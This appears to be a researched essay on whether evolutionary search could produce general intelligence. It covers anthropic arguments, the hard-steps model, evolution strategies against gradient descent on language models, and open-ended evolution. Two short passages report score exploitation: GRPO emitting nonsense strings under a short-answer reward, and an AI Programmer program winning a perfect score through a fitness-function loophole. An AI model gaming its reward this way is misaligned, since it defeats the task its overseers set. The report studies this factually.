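Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to show the two main approaches. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

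Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here the people God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails. Finding that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

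Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so you start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely. Learning your room number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, which leaves you at even odds.

The rooms in this example correspond to planets. If we apply self-sampling to the group of evolved intelligent beings, everyone in the group comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, whether that is common or rare. Our own existence therefore isn't evidence either way. Features that intelligence doesn't require are better evidence of how often they evolve. If we initially thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding echolocating bats on Earth would make the 100% figure a hundred times as likely as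 the 1% figure.

The self-indication assumption strongly supports the argument from evolution, because there would be far more observers if intelligence evolves easily. If the easy and hard hypotheses start out equally likely, the assumption makes the easy one 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one. Even evidence favoring the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one would barely matter.

There are limits to how easily intelligence can evolve. If it usually appeared quickly, few observers would find, as we do, that it took billions of years on their planet. If it were common and could spread between stars, another civilisation might have settled the Earth before we evolved. The self-indication assumption therefore favours an intermediate difficulty, or some barrier that stops civilisations after they appear. Shulman and Bostrom add that the assumption makes it much more likely that we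 live in a computer simulation, because simulations could contain so many observers like us.

The self-indication assumption leads to these strong conclusions with very little evidence about biology, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. It also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to an infinite world full of observers like us must become certain of it. Some philosophers accept that, but those who don't can't use the assumption to support the argument from evolution and have to look at the evolutionary record instead.

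### What octopuses and crows add

Under self-sampling, our existence guarantees only that every step towards human intelligence happened at least once. If a difficult-looking ability also evolved separately in animals outside our own line, which biologists call convergent evolution, that is evidence that it wasn't so difficult.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

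These cases make it unlikely that getting from simple nervous systems to crow-like abilities takes extraordinary luck, but they leave two gaps. One is that the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, as Shulman notes in a set of slides, so all its descendants would have benefited from the same piece of luck. Eyes show how this could happen, because they have evolved in many lines with very different structures, yet all use proteins from the same family and some of the same control genes, which their common ancestor already had.

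The second gap is between crows and people, because human-level intelligence has appeared only once. It may be hard to reach, or the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. People are the dominant tool users and have outlived every other human species, so we might be alone even if the last step was easy. The brains of octopuses and crows may also work in ways that don't lead any further, just as a chess program that plays better than any person doesn't become a general intelligence when it is improved.

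The first gap is less serious for a programmer, because someone who starts with simulated neurons doesn't have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells, however lucky those were. Present models might still leave out some needed property of real neurons, or of the way they were first connected. Starting with simulated neurons doesn't provide a similar shortcut across the gap between crows and people.

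### The dispute over hard steps

The timing of evolution is also evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about four billion years to appear on a planet that will be habitable for perhaps five and a half billion. He saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star like the Sun, so it is more likely to be much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect intelligence to have appeared early in the Earth's history. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, so that most planets like ours never produce intelligence and the Earth is an exception.

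The same reasoning gives a limit on how many lucky steps there were. A "hard step" is one that would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compared the steps to a row of locks that a burglar must open by trial and error within an hour. We hear only from the burglars who succeed. Even if one lock takes ten hours on average and another a million years, the successful burglars will have spent about the same time on each, because anyone who took longer ran out of time.

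In this model, the completion times of n hard steps behave like n points placed at random in the habitable period. They divide it into n + 1 parts of equal average length, and the last part is the time left after the final step. If the Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, that part is a fifth of the whole, which is the average for four hard steps.

The model fits the Earth's timing less well as the number of hard steps grows. With n steps, the share of successful planets that finish by time t, in a habitable period of length T, is (t/T)ⁿ. For the Earth, t/T is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8. With 7 steps the share is 0.8⁷, or 21%, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from Hanson. With 20 steps it is about 1%, and with 100 it is about one in five billion. The model therefore rules out luck having sped up the evolution of intelligence at hundreds of points. It also makes more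 than one hard step very unlikely in the six million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees.

This supports the argument from evolution, but less than it seems to. There is no limit to how improbable a single evolutionary step can be, and one very improbable step between crow and human intelligence would be enough to keep a simulation from reaching the human level.

In 2025 Daniel Mills and three colleagues argued in *Science Advances* that there may have been no hard steps. They suggested that intelligence took four billion years because the Earth took that long to become suitable for complex life, above all by gaining enough oxygen in the air, and that complex life then evolved without great luck. Steps that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lines dying out, or the first species to take a step may have prevented others from taking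 it too.

Carter's model can accommodate built-in delays, such as the wait for oxygen. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered such delays and found that they lower the maximum number of hard steps. But a delay doesn't show whether the remaining steps were hard. If Mills and colleagues are right, the timing is much weaker evidence that intelligence is rare than Carter thought.

If a lack of oxygen held evolution back, a computer simulation could avoid that delay. Shulman and Bostrom's other explanation is a dead end in which the first workable nervous system spreads everywhere, even though a different one would have led further. A genetic algorithm can fail in the same way, when an early design fills the population before a better one has had time to develop. NEAT reduces that risk for networks with a handful of units by dividing the population into species.

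## How do evolution and gradient descent compare on large networks?

Nobody knows how much computation a clever search could save over natural evolution. But researchers can compare evolutionary methods directly with gradient descent when they are only setting a network's weights. Gradient descent became the standard because the computation it saves over evolutionary methods grows with the size of the network.

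### One backward pass or a billion guesses

Backpropagation finds the slope for every weight in a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network. A training step therefore takes about as much computation as running the network three times, whether it has ten weights or a billion.

An evolutionary method can instead change all the weights slightly at random and rerun the network to see how the score changes. This measures the slope in only one direction, while a network with d weights has d independent directions.

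The d slopes make up the gradient, and the sum of their squares measures how steep the error is overall. By Pythagoras's theorem, this sum is the same for any d directions at right angles to one another. A random perturbation is equally likely to point in any direction, so the squared slope along it is on average 1/d of the sum. That is a tenth if d is 10 and a billionth if d is 1 billion.

Suppose the error is shaped like a bowl that curves equally in every direction. The best step along the gradient goes straight to the bottom, while the best step along a random direction removes, on average, 1/d of the remaining error, where d is the number of weights. With 10 weights, about 22 random steps remove 90% of the error. With a billion weights, the same improvement takes about 2.3 billion steps. The error of a real network has a less regular shape, and gradient descent needs many steps too,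 but the comparison shows why few people expected random perturbations to train large networks.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy combines many perturbations into one update. It makes N copies of the network, adds a different random perturbation to the weights of each, and scores them all. It then multiplies each perturbation by its score, takes the average, and adds a multiple of that average to the original weights:

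θ_new = θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Nε_N)/N

Here θ is the list of weights, ε₁ is the first perturbation, F₁ is its score, and α sets the size of the step.

The single-weight example from the first section shows why this works. The weight was 3, the input 2 and the right answer 10. If the score is minus the squared error, a perturbation of +0.1 gives a weight of 3.1 and a score of −14.44, while a perturbation of −0.1 gives a weight of 2.9 and a score of −17.64. Multiplying each perturbation by its score gives −1.444 and +1.764, which average +0.16, so the weight goes up. Dividing 0.16 by the square of the perturbation, 0.01, gives 16, the same size as the slope found with calculus.

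Many programs first rescale the scores so that their average is zero. The update then moves the weights towards copies that did better than average and away from copies that did worse. Every copy affects the update, whereas a genetic algorithm would select some copies and discard the rest. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) classed evolution strategies as gradient-based because they estimate the gradient from random samples. On that view, the method's successes only partly support the idea that evolutionary search can find intelligent networks.

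Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI revived the method for modern networks. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, they pointed out that skipping the backward pass saves about two thirds of the computation in each trial, and possibly a much larger share of the memory. The method is also easy to run on many machines. If they all know one another's random seeds, each can reconstruct every perturbation, so a machine has to send out only its score. In gradient-based training, machines have to exchange a slope for every weight.

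Evolution strategies also need only a total score at the end of a trial, so the reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, and the network can contain non-differentiable parts. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle delayed rewards too, but its gradient estimate gets noisier as the number of actions grows, which does not happen with an evolution strategy.

### Games and simulated robots

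Salimans and colleagues used evolution to train networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to control simulated robots. On the harder hopping and walking tasks, the evolved networks needed seven or eight times as much practice as networks trained by a gradient-based method, though on some easier tasks they needed less. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

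The team also trained larger networks to play 51 Atari games from the picture on the screen. Training took about an hour per game on 720 cores. The evolution strategy beat a gradient-based method called A3C on 23 games and lost on 28. It used about the same amount of computation as A3C but three times as many frames of play, so its main advantage was that extra machines made it faster. At first, the perturbed networks in some games took the same action whatever was on the screen, which the researchers fixed by changing how the network processed its inputs.

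Such and colleagues at Uber then tried a genetic algorithm on Atari networks with more than four million weights. They knew of no larger network evolved with a simple genetic algorithm. The program kept a population of 1,000 networks, chose the best as parents, and made each child by copying a parent and adding random noise to all its weights. The best network survived unchanged, and there was no crossover. A run took about four hours on one desktop computer with four graphics processors, or one hour on 720 cores.

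On 13 games, the genetic algorithm did about as well overall as the evolution strategy, A3C and DQN, another gradient-based method, but results varied widely between games. In Frostbite the genetic algorithm scored 4,536 to DQN's 797, while in Asterix it scored 1,850 to A3C's 22,140. It also learned to make the humanoid walk, but took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and did slightly worse.

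The researchers also tried random search, which generated networks from scratch and kept the best. It lost to the genetic algorithm on every game, so selection helped. But random search beat DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three, and A3C on six. That suggests some of these games were easier than people had thought, which weakens the case that genetic algorithms can search millions of dimensions in general.

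Language models are a much larger problem. In one 2024 attempt, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to adjust about 9.5 million weights in a Transformer, but it did worse than a standard gradient method.

### Thirty perturbations for seven billion weights

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they use gradient descent to train the model to predict enormous amounts of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further to improve it at particular tasks. When a program can check the answers to a task, they often use reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, in which the model writes several answers and backpropagation makes it more likely to write answers like the better ones.

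Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy to fine-tune every weight in models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, with only 30 perturbations per update. Salimans and colleagues had used far more in 2017, on far smaller networks, though accounts of the number differ. Qiu and colleagues give 10,000, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440. By the argument from dimensions, 30 perturbations of 7 billion weights should capture about four billionths of the squared gradient.

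The models nevertheless improved a great deal. The main test was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The evolution strategy raised a 7-billion-weight model's score from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning result was 55.1%. The evolution strategy also scored higher than reinforcement learning on the other six models. In another experiment, which rewarded short answers, the reinforcement learning method GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers penalised it for changing the model too much. The evolution strategy did not do this, even without a penalty.

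Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two smaller models and got a different result. These are the Countdown scores for the models that both teams tested, with the better of Qiu and colleagues' two GRPO settings:

| Model | Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
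|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO did far better when the second team ran it, so much of evolution's advantage in the first study probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. Across four tasks and two models, Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by less than five percentage points. In its 2026 ICML version, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* claims to outperform "established RL implementations", a narrower claim than beating reinforcement learning itself. It is still remarkable that evolution strategies came close to GRPO with 30 perturbations.

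Which method does better also depends on how many tries the model gets. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using the same amount of computation. GRPO improved single-try accuracy more, but the evolution strategy did better when the model had 16 or 32 tries and needed only one right answer. In 15 of 18 comparisons, training with GRPO on easy maths problems left the model worse than before training at both 16 and 32 tries. Ba and colleagues point to a similar result in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026).

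The disagreement about forgetting is harder to settle. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and kept testing it on an older skill, choosing sensible endings for short passages. Under the evolution strategy, Countdown scores levelled off after about 200 updates, but the older skill kept declining and eventually fell by about 10%. Under GRPO, the older skill stayed steady, and the weights moved only about a thousandth as far. Ba and colleagues replied that most of the evolution strategy's extra movement has little effect and that overfitting to small training sets better explains the forgetting. In their tests, models largely kept their other abilities when the training settings were suitable. Forgetting is therefore a risk, but it can apparently be avoided.

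### Cheaper perturbations

In ordinary evolution strategies, large populations are slow to evaluate because each copy of the model has different weights, and graphics processors are fast when they can use the same weights for many inputs. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, avoids this problem by using low-rank perturbations, which a program can build from a few short lists of numbers.

A layer that connects 4,096 units to another 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, so an ordinary perturbation needs that many random numbers. The simplest EGGROLL perturbation needs two lists of 4,096 random numbers, and the change in each weight is the product of one number from each list. The program can then run the original layer for all the perturbed copies together and add a correction for each copy, which takes little compute. With large populations and billion-weight models, this made training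 about a hundred times faster. Each perturbation is very restricted, but the average of thousands of them can change the layer in any direction.

Restricting perturbations to low rank seems to do little harm. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that in a layer of width 4,096, the simplest low-rank perturbations add only 0.098% to the random variation in the update, if the score changes roughly linearly nearby. They also developed a version of EGGROLL that scores each perturbation once instead of twice. In 14 fine-tuning experiments on models of up to 14 billion weights, this version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none.

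Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune a 14-billion-weight model for 12 hours on 32 graphics processors. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on one set of competition maths problems and from 7% to 33% on another, but only from 11% to 13% on a third. They could not compare this with GRPO, which needed too much memory. On a smaller model, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown in the time GRPO took to reach 23%. Both were RWKV models, which need less memory for each answer than Transformers and so leave room for more copies. On Transformers, EGGROLL did about as well as GRPO.

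### Why so few perturbations are enough

The 1/d calculation still holds for these models. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) split each update into a useful part, along the gradient, and an irrelevant part at right angles to it. The irrelevant part is about √(d/N) times as long as the useful part. With 7 billion weights (d) and 30 perturbations (N), the weights move about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit along the gradient. As Dailey and colleagues note, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found that the total movement over a whole training run matches a random walk to within a few percent.

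This irrelevant movement raises the error only in directions where the error curves, so it was a mistake to assume that all of it does harm. Suppose the error curves equally in k directions and is flat in the others. In a simple version of Dailey and colleagues' model, the best update from N perturbations makes about N/k as much progress as the best step along the exact gradient, provided N is much smaller than k. If the error curves in all 7 billion directions, 30 perturbations make about four billionths as much progress. If it curves in only 3,000, they make a hundredth as much, which is slow but useful.

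Independent work also suggests that few directions matter in fine-tuning. Salimans and colleagues had already pointed out that feeding a simple model every input twice doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that fine-tuning can work about as well when it searches a much smaller space than the full set of weights. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few sharply curved directions account for most of the improvement.

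Ba and colleagues found that larger pretrained models needed fewer perturbations, whereas they would need more if every weight mattered equally. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved capable models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with only two perturbations at a time. They had to turn off the usual rescaling of scores, which converts any two different scores to +1 and −1, however small the difference.

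Dailey and colleagues also found that, for most of a training run, all 30 perturbed copies could be worse than the original model and the update would still improve it. The perturbations are all almost exactly the same length, so they do roughly the same amount of general damage. The differences between the scores still show which directions are less bad, and averaging cancels much of the damage. Moving a short way towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked, but less well.

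With perturbations of that size, a genetic algorithm that replaced the original only when a copy beat it could have made progress early in training, when some copies were better, but would then have stalled. Smaller perturbations did produce some better copies, but evolution strategies trained more slowly with them because the differences between scores were mostly noise. So the success of evolution strategies on language models doesn't show that a genetic algorithm would do as well.

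### Training from nothing

All the language models in these fine-tuning experiments had already been pretrained. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) gives evidence that pretraining made the search much easier. Gan and Isola added random perturbations to models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights and counted how many improved accuracy on a task. The share of perturbations that helped grew with the size of the model. They then tried a method without repeated updates, which tests up to 5,000 random perturbations, keeps the 50 best and combines their answers by vote. It was competitive with GRPO and evolution strategies, although some of the improvement came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

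If random guessing works this well near a pretrained model, evolutionary search succeeding there is weak evidence that it is powerful. Gan and Isola describe untrained networks as a "needle in a haystack", because good solutions are far away and extremely rare. In a small experiment, they trained a network to continue curves such as waves and straight lines. Random perturbations of the trained network produced many plausible continuations. Perturbing an untrained network barely changed the shape of its predictions, and none of a thousand attempts came close to the right line.

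Evolution strategies can train some networks from random weights. They did so for the Atari and robot networks of 2017, and Dailey and colleagues used them, with 16 perturbations per update, to train a 60,000-weight network to read handwritten digits. For language, the best evidence comes from Sarkar and colleagues, who trained a small model to predict text one character at a time. The model used only whole numbers and had six layers, each 256 units wide. An ordinary Transformer of those dimensions has about five million weights.

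The populations tested ranged from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest gave an error of 3.40 bits per character-sized unit of text, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size. A population of 2 did much worse. The largest run used about 180 times as many processor-hours as the Transformer. The comparison also favored the evolution strategy, because the Transformer used a basic form of gradient descent and small batches, and the two networks had different designs. Still, the experiment shows that evolution can train a language model from random weights, and that more computation can partly make up for limited data.

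Training a model with millions of weights from scratch took up to a million perturbations per update, but fine-tuning one with billions took only 30. If the number of perturbations had to grow in proportion to the number of weights, training a model a thousand times as large as the first would take about a billion per update. That may be too pessimistic, since nobody has measured how the number grows with model size. But there is no evidence yet that an evolution strategy could pretrain a leading language model at a realistic cost.

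### What gradient-trained networks can do in late 2026

Networks trained by gradient descent now strongly support the premise that neural networks can be generally intelligent, because a single network can do many kinds of work. In March 2026 Gan and Isola tested the same language models on maths problems, programming, story writing and chemistry. In November 2026 Dailey and colleagues disclosed that generative AI tools had helped implement their methods and supplied critical ingredients for their proofs. Evolution probably had little or no part in setting the weights of such models. Developers don't publish everything about their training, but gradient descent is the standard method for pretraining, and in January 2026 Abdi and colleagues described existing methods for fine-tuning language models as exclusively gradient-based.

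## Why do evolutionary runs stop producing anything new?

A computer that is ten times as fast can run a genetic algorithm for ten times as many generations in the same time. This helps only if the extra generations keep producing new abilities, and usually they don't. According to *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), most artificial evolutionary systems adapt quickly at first, settle on a locally good solution and then stagnate. Life on Earth, by contrast, has kept producing new and more complex forms for billions of years. Researchers call an evolutionary process open-ended if it does this without limit, but *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that they have not fully agreed on a definition.

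### Four ways to get stuck

The four-digit weights from the first section illustrate the main causes. Suppose the right weight is 8, written 1000, and the best candidate so far is 7, written 0111, which misses by only 1. Flipping any one digit gives 6, 5, 3 or 15, which all miss by more, so selection rejects them. The candidate is at a local optimum, meaning it is better than everything one small step away but is not the best overall. To turn 0111 into 1000, a mutation has to flip all four digits at once. If each digit has a 1% chance of flipping, that happens in one child in 100 million.

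Recombination could find the answer much sooner. Crossing 1100 (12) with 0000 (0) after the first digit produces 1000 as one child. But these parents are 4 and 8 away from the answer, so a search that keeps only the best candidates will probably have discarded them. Once the population has lost its diversity and every member is a copy of 0111, crossing any two of them gives 0111 again.

If the right weight is 20, four binary digits cannot express it, however long the search runs. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes three levels of novelty that Banzhaf and colleagues proposed. Variation is a new case within a fixed description, such as another four-digit string. Innovation changes the description, for example by adding a fifth digit. Transformation changes the language in which descriptions are written. Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended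 only if it continually produces innovation and transformation, whereas a genetic algorithm with a fixed encoding produces only variation.

A search can also stop because it has succeeded. When the score reaches 1000, the error is zero and no further change can improve the score. A fitness function for balancing two poles rewards only balancing them.

Faster hardware shortens the wait for a rare mutation, and more memory allows a larger and more varied population. Neither changes what the encoding can represent or what the fitness function selects for.

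### Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra more than thirty years ago. Programs that could copy themselves competed for memory and processor time. There was no explicit fitness function, and the programs that copied themselves most successfully became common. Ray's original program had 80 instructions, but parasites of about 45 soon evolved that lacked copying code and used their neighbours'. Hosts then evolved resistance, other programs exploited the parasites, and cheats invaded groups of cooperating programs, as *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts in The Brighter Side of News.

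In Tierra, a single ancestor gave rise to a remarkable range of behaviour, but this variety levelled off. Shorter programs can copy themselves sooner, so evolution often made programs shorter. They evolved new ways to exploit one another but did not keep gaining more complex abilities.

Avida, a later system, gives each program its own protected memory and rewards it for performing logic tasks. In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine tasks, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest task evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of 50 when it was the only task rewarded. The easier tasks had served as stepping stones, which the experimenters had chosen. Once a program performs all nine, no rewarded tasks remain for it to evolve, although it can still become more efficient. In other Avida experiments, parasites repeatedly drove their hosts to evolve more complex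 functions, which suggests that rivals can create some of the new demands that a fixed list of tasks lacks.

### Why nobody evolves software

In 2016, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy posted an April Fools' joke that Google was laying off programmers because it would now develop software mostly by evolving neural networks. A few journalists asked him about the story, and he began to wonder why it wasn't true, which led to his paper *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018).

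He argued that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. By "non-trivial" he meant a program that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write. He also pointed out that if evolutionary runs kept producing interesting results, scientists would leave them running forever, but nobody did. A run that John Koza's group described as extraordinarily long lasted 28.8 days.

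His main example was Becker and Gottschlich's *AI Programmer* (2017), which evolved programs in a very simple programming language. A program that prints "hi" took 5,700 generations to evolve, and one that prints "I love all humans" took 6,057,200. The second text is eight and a half times as long but took more than a thousand times as many generations.

The method performed better in the full results than these figures suggest. The same system took only 2,600 generations, or 49 seconds, to evolve a more interesting program that reverses any text the user types. "Hi!" took twice as many generations as "hello world", so the number of generations is a poor measure of difficulty. Even so, most of the programs were short beginner exercises, and they support Yampolskiy's general point.

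Yampolskiy considered six explanations:

1. **The programmers were incompetent.** He thought it very unlikely that thousands of researchers had all made mistakes.
2. **The algorithms don't represent evolution properly.** He replied that critics who know what is missing should program it and show that it works.
3. **The environments are too simple.** He rejected this because the internet and virtual worlds are already very complex. But a complex environment helps only if it rewards gradually harder abilities, and the internet doesn't do that for a random program.
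4. **The computers are too slow.** He chose this one.
5. **Software can't evolve by small steps.** He thought this would also cast doubt on the evolution of species. That doesn't follow, because a random change to a program usually breaks it, and genetic code is more robust.
6. **Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete.** He said this would be an extraordinary claim, to consider only after ruling out the others.

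He chose computation partly because neural networks had disappointed people for decades until they had enough data and computing power. He also cited estimates of the computation in natural evolution, including Shulman and Bostrom's. But those estimates are for evolving whole organisms or brains, so they don't explain why evolution fails to produce an hour's worth of code, which is a far smaller target.

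In his conclusion, he gives a different reason, which is that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, so there may be no path of small improvements through it. Faster hardware will eventually solve the problem if slow computers are the main obstacle, but if there is no such path, it will only speed up the guessing.

Language models now write programs that would take a person much longer than an hour. Machines can therefore find good programs in a large, discrete space, provided that something better than chance proposes the code. Yampolskiy also quoted a description of automatic programming as a contradiction in terms, which no longer holds. More computation did help, as he expected, but by training models through gradient descent on code that people had written.

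His narrower claim has held up better. AutoML-Zero is perhaps the closest thing to a counterexample, since a programmer might well need an hour to write the network and training code it evolved. But people had narrowed its search in advance.

### Getting the score without doing the job

Selection acts on the score, so it does nothing to preserve qualities that the score leaves out. It also favours any trick that raises the score, intended or not, and an easy trick may turn up long before a real solution.

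In a simple case from *AI Programmer*, the fitness function for printing "hi" compared the first two characters of a program's output with the target and gave up to 256 points for each, depending on how close it was. The winning program had random characters after the useful code, including unmatched brackets. It still got a perfect score because the system ran each program until it failed and scored whatever it had printed by then.

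For "I love all humans", the researchers gave up to 10 extra points for output of the right length, which corrected an omission they had noticed in the fitness function. A fitness function for general intelligence would have many more omissions, and its writers would have to find them by examining programs they might not understand.

### Rewarding what is different

In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, one of the inventors of NEAT, proposed ignoring the goal. Their method, novelty search, scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours found so far. They tested it on simulated robots in a maze where the most direct route towards the exit led to a dead end. Rewarding robots for getting close to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search solved it in 39, because robots that reached the dead end scored poorly once others had been there.

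A maze has a limited number of places to go. In a much larger space, novelty search can spend all its time on new but useless behaviours.

Quality-diversity methods still select partly for performance. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the experimenter chooses features and divides their possible values into a grid. For walking robots, the features might be height and weight. Ten ranges of each give 100 cells, and the program keeps only the fastest robot in each cell. A slow, tall robot can survive because it competes only with robots of similar height and weight, and a short, fast descendant of that robot can take over a different cell.

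*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) credits quality-diversity methods with solving previously unsolvable problems, including the video game Montezuma's Revenge, but notes that these methods don't keep inventing new problems. Once good robots fill all 100 cells, the search can only refine them.

### POET and its obstacle courses

POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, invents problems and solves them at the same time. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a test in which neural networks with about 2,800 weights controlled a two-legged simulated robot. The program started with one network on flat ground and repeated three steps:

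1. **Make new courses.** When a network scored at least 200 on its course, about enough to reach the end, the program could mutate the course. It kept a new course only if the current network scored between 50 and 300 on it, so that it was neither hopeless nor trivial, and it gave priority to the most unusual ones.
2. **Train the networks.** An evolution strategy improved each network on its own course, using 512 perturbations per update.
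3. **Swap networks.** The program tried copies of each network on other courses and replaced the resident network if a newcomer did better.

POET produced robots that could cross difficult combinations of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. Swapping networks between courses was essential for the hardest ones, because a network trained only on such a course could get stuck in a bad way of walking. A skill learned on a different course sometimes helped it improve again.

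But each course was a short list of settings for five kinds of obstacle feature, and every setting had a maximum. The upper limit on stump height started at 0.4 and rose by 0.2 per mutation, reaching its maximum of 5 after 23 increases. Wang and colleagues later wrote that the original system was bound to run out of new courses.

Their enhanced version used a small evolving network to draw the ground, much as HyperNEAT uses one to set weights, so the terrain could become far more intricate. It also had a better test of whether a course was new. The program ranked all the robots' networks by how well they did on each course and looked for courses that produced different rankings. For instance, a robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but may come first among high stumps.

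Wang and colleagues called the result a definitive demonstration of open-endedness, which seems too strong. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, expected POET to level off once its robots could cross every possible terrain. However strange the terrain becomes, the robot only has to walk across it.

Hughes and colleagues give another example, AdA, a system that learned by reinforcement learning in a virtual world with 25 billion possible tasks. New abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They thought that a longer run with ten times as much computation would almost certainly not have kept new abilities coming, but that using the extra computation for a larger network and a richer set of tasks could have.

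### Evolving the learner and its world

In 2019, Clune, who also worked on POET, proposed an "AI-generating algorithm" that would search for a network's layout, its learning algorithm and its training tasks all at once. People currently choose all three. Such an algorithm might start from something very simple and end with general intelligence, and it would not have to use a genetic algorithm for every part. POET automated some of the choice of tasks, but people still chose the layout and the learning algorithm. Nobody has yet shown that combining the three searches leads to general intelligence.

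In *Seeding the Singularity for A.I*, Kraikivski (2019) proposed starting even lower, with programs that were about as intelligent as bacteria and could learn, acquire skills and copy themselves. Researchers could then see whether the programs became more intelligent without help. Kraikivski acknowledged that growth might come in jumps separated by long periods of stagnation. The paper reports no results from such an experiment.

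Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI will have to be open-ended, and they give a mathematical definition that depends on an observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting the system's product number T after seeing the first t products. The system must meet two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ for which ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
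- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In other words, some later outputs will always be harder to predict, but studying more of the past makes any given one easier to predict. A television showing random noise fails the novelty test once the observer has learned what noise is like. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it fails the learnability test, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

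The definition allows progress to slow down. For example, prediction errors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on always increase but never exceed 1.

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI would have to make discoveries that no person could, and that a model trained once on a fixed collection of data can't go on surprising someone who has learned everything in it. This is a good reason to want a system that gathers new evidence, but calling such a system "essential" is harder to justify, since a machine could outdo people at every existing task and still stop improving. The argument is also not a particular reason to prefer genetic algorithms, because the paper lists evolution as one of four overlapping routes to such a system, along with reinforcement learning, self-improvement and the automatic creation of tasks.

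### Recent experiments

*Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) links continued diversity to frequent cell death. In its experiments, small neural networks copy themselves across a grid. In one run, cells died often enough to leave empty space, and different lineages continued to coexist. In another, the networks filled the grid, few cells died, and the population settled into stable colonies. These results measure diversity, though, which can persist without any new abilities.

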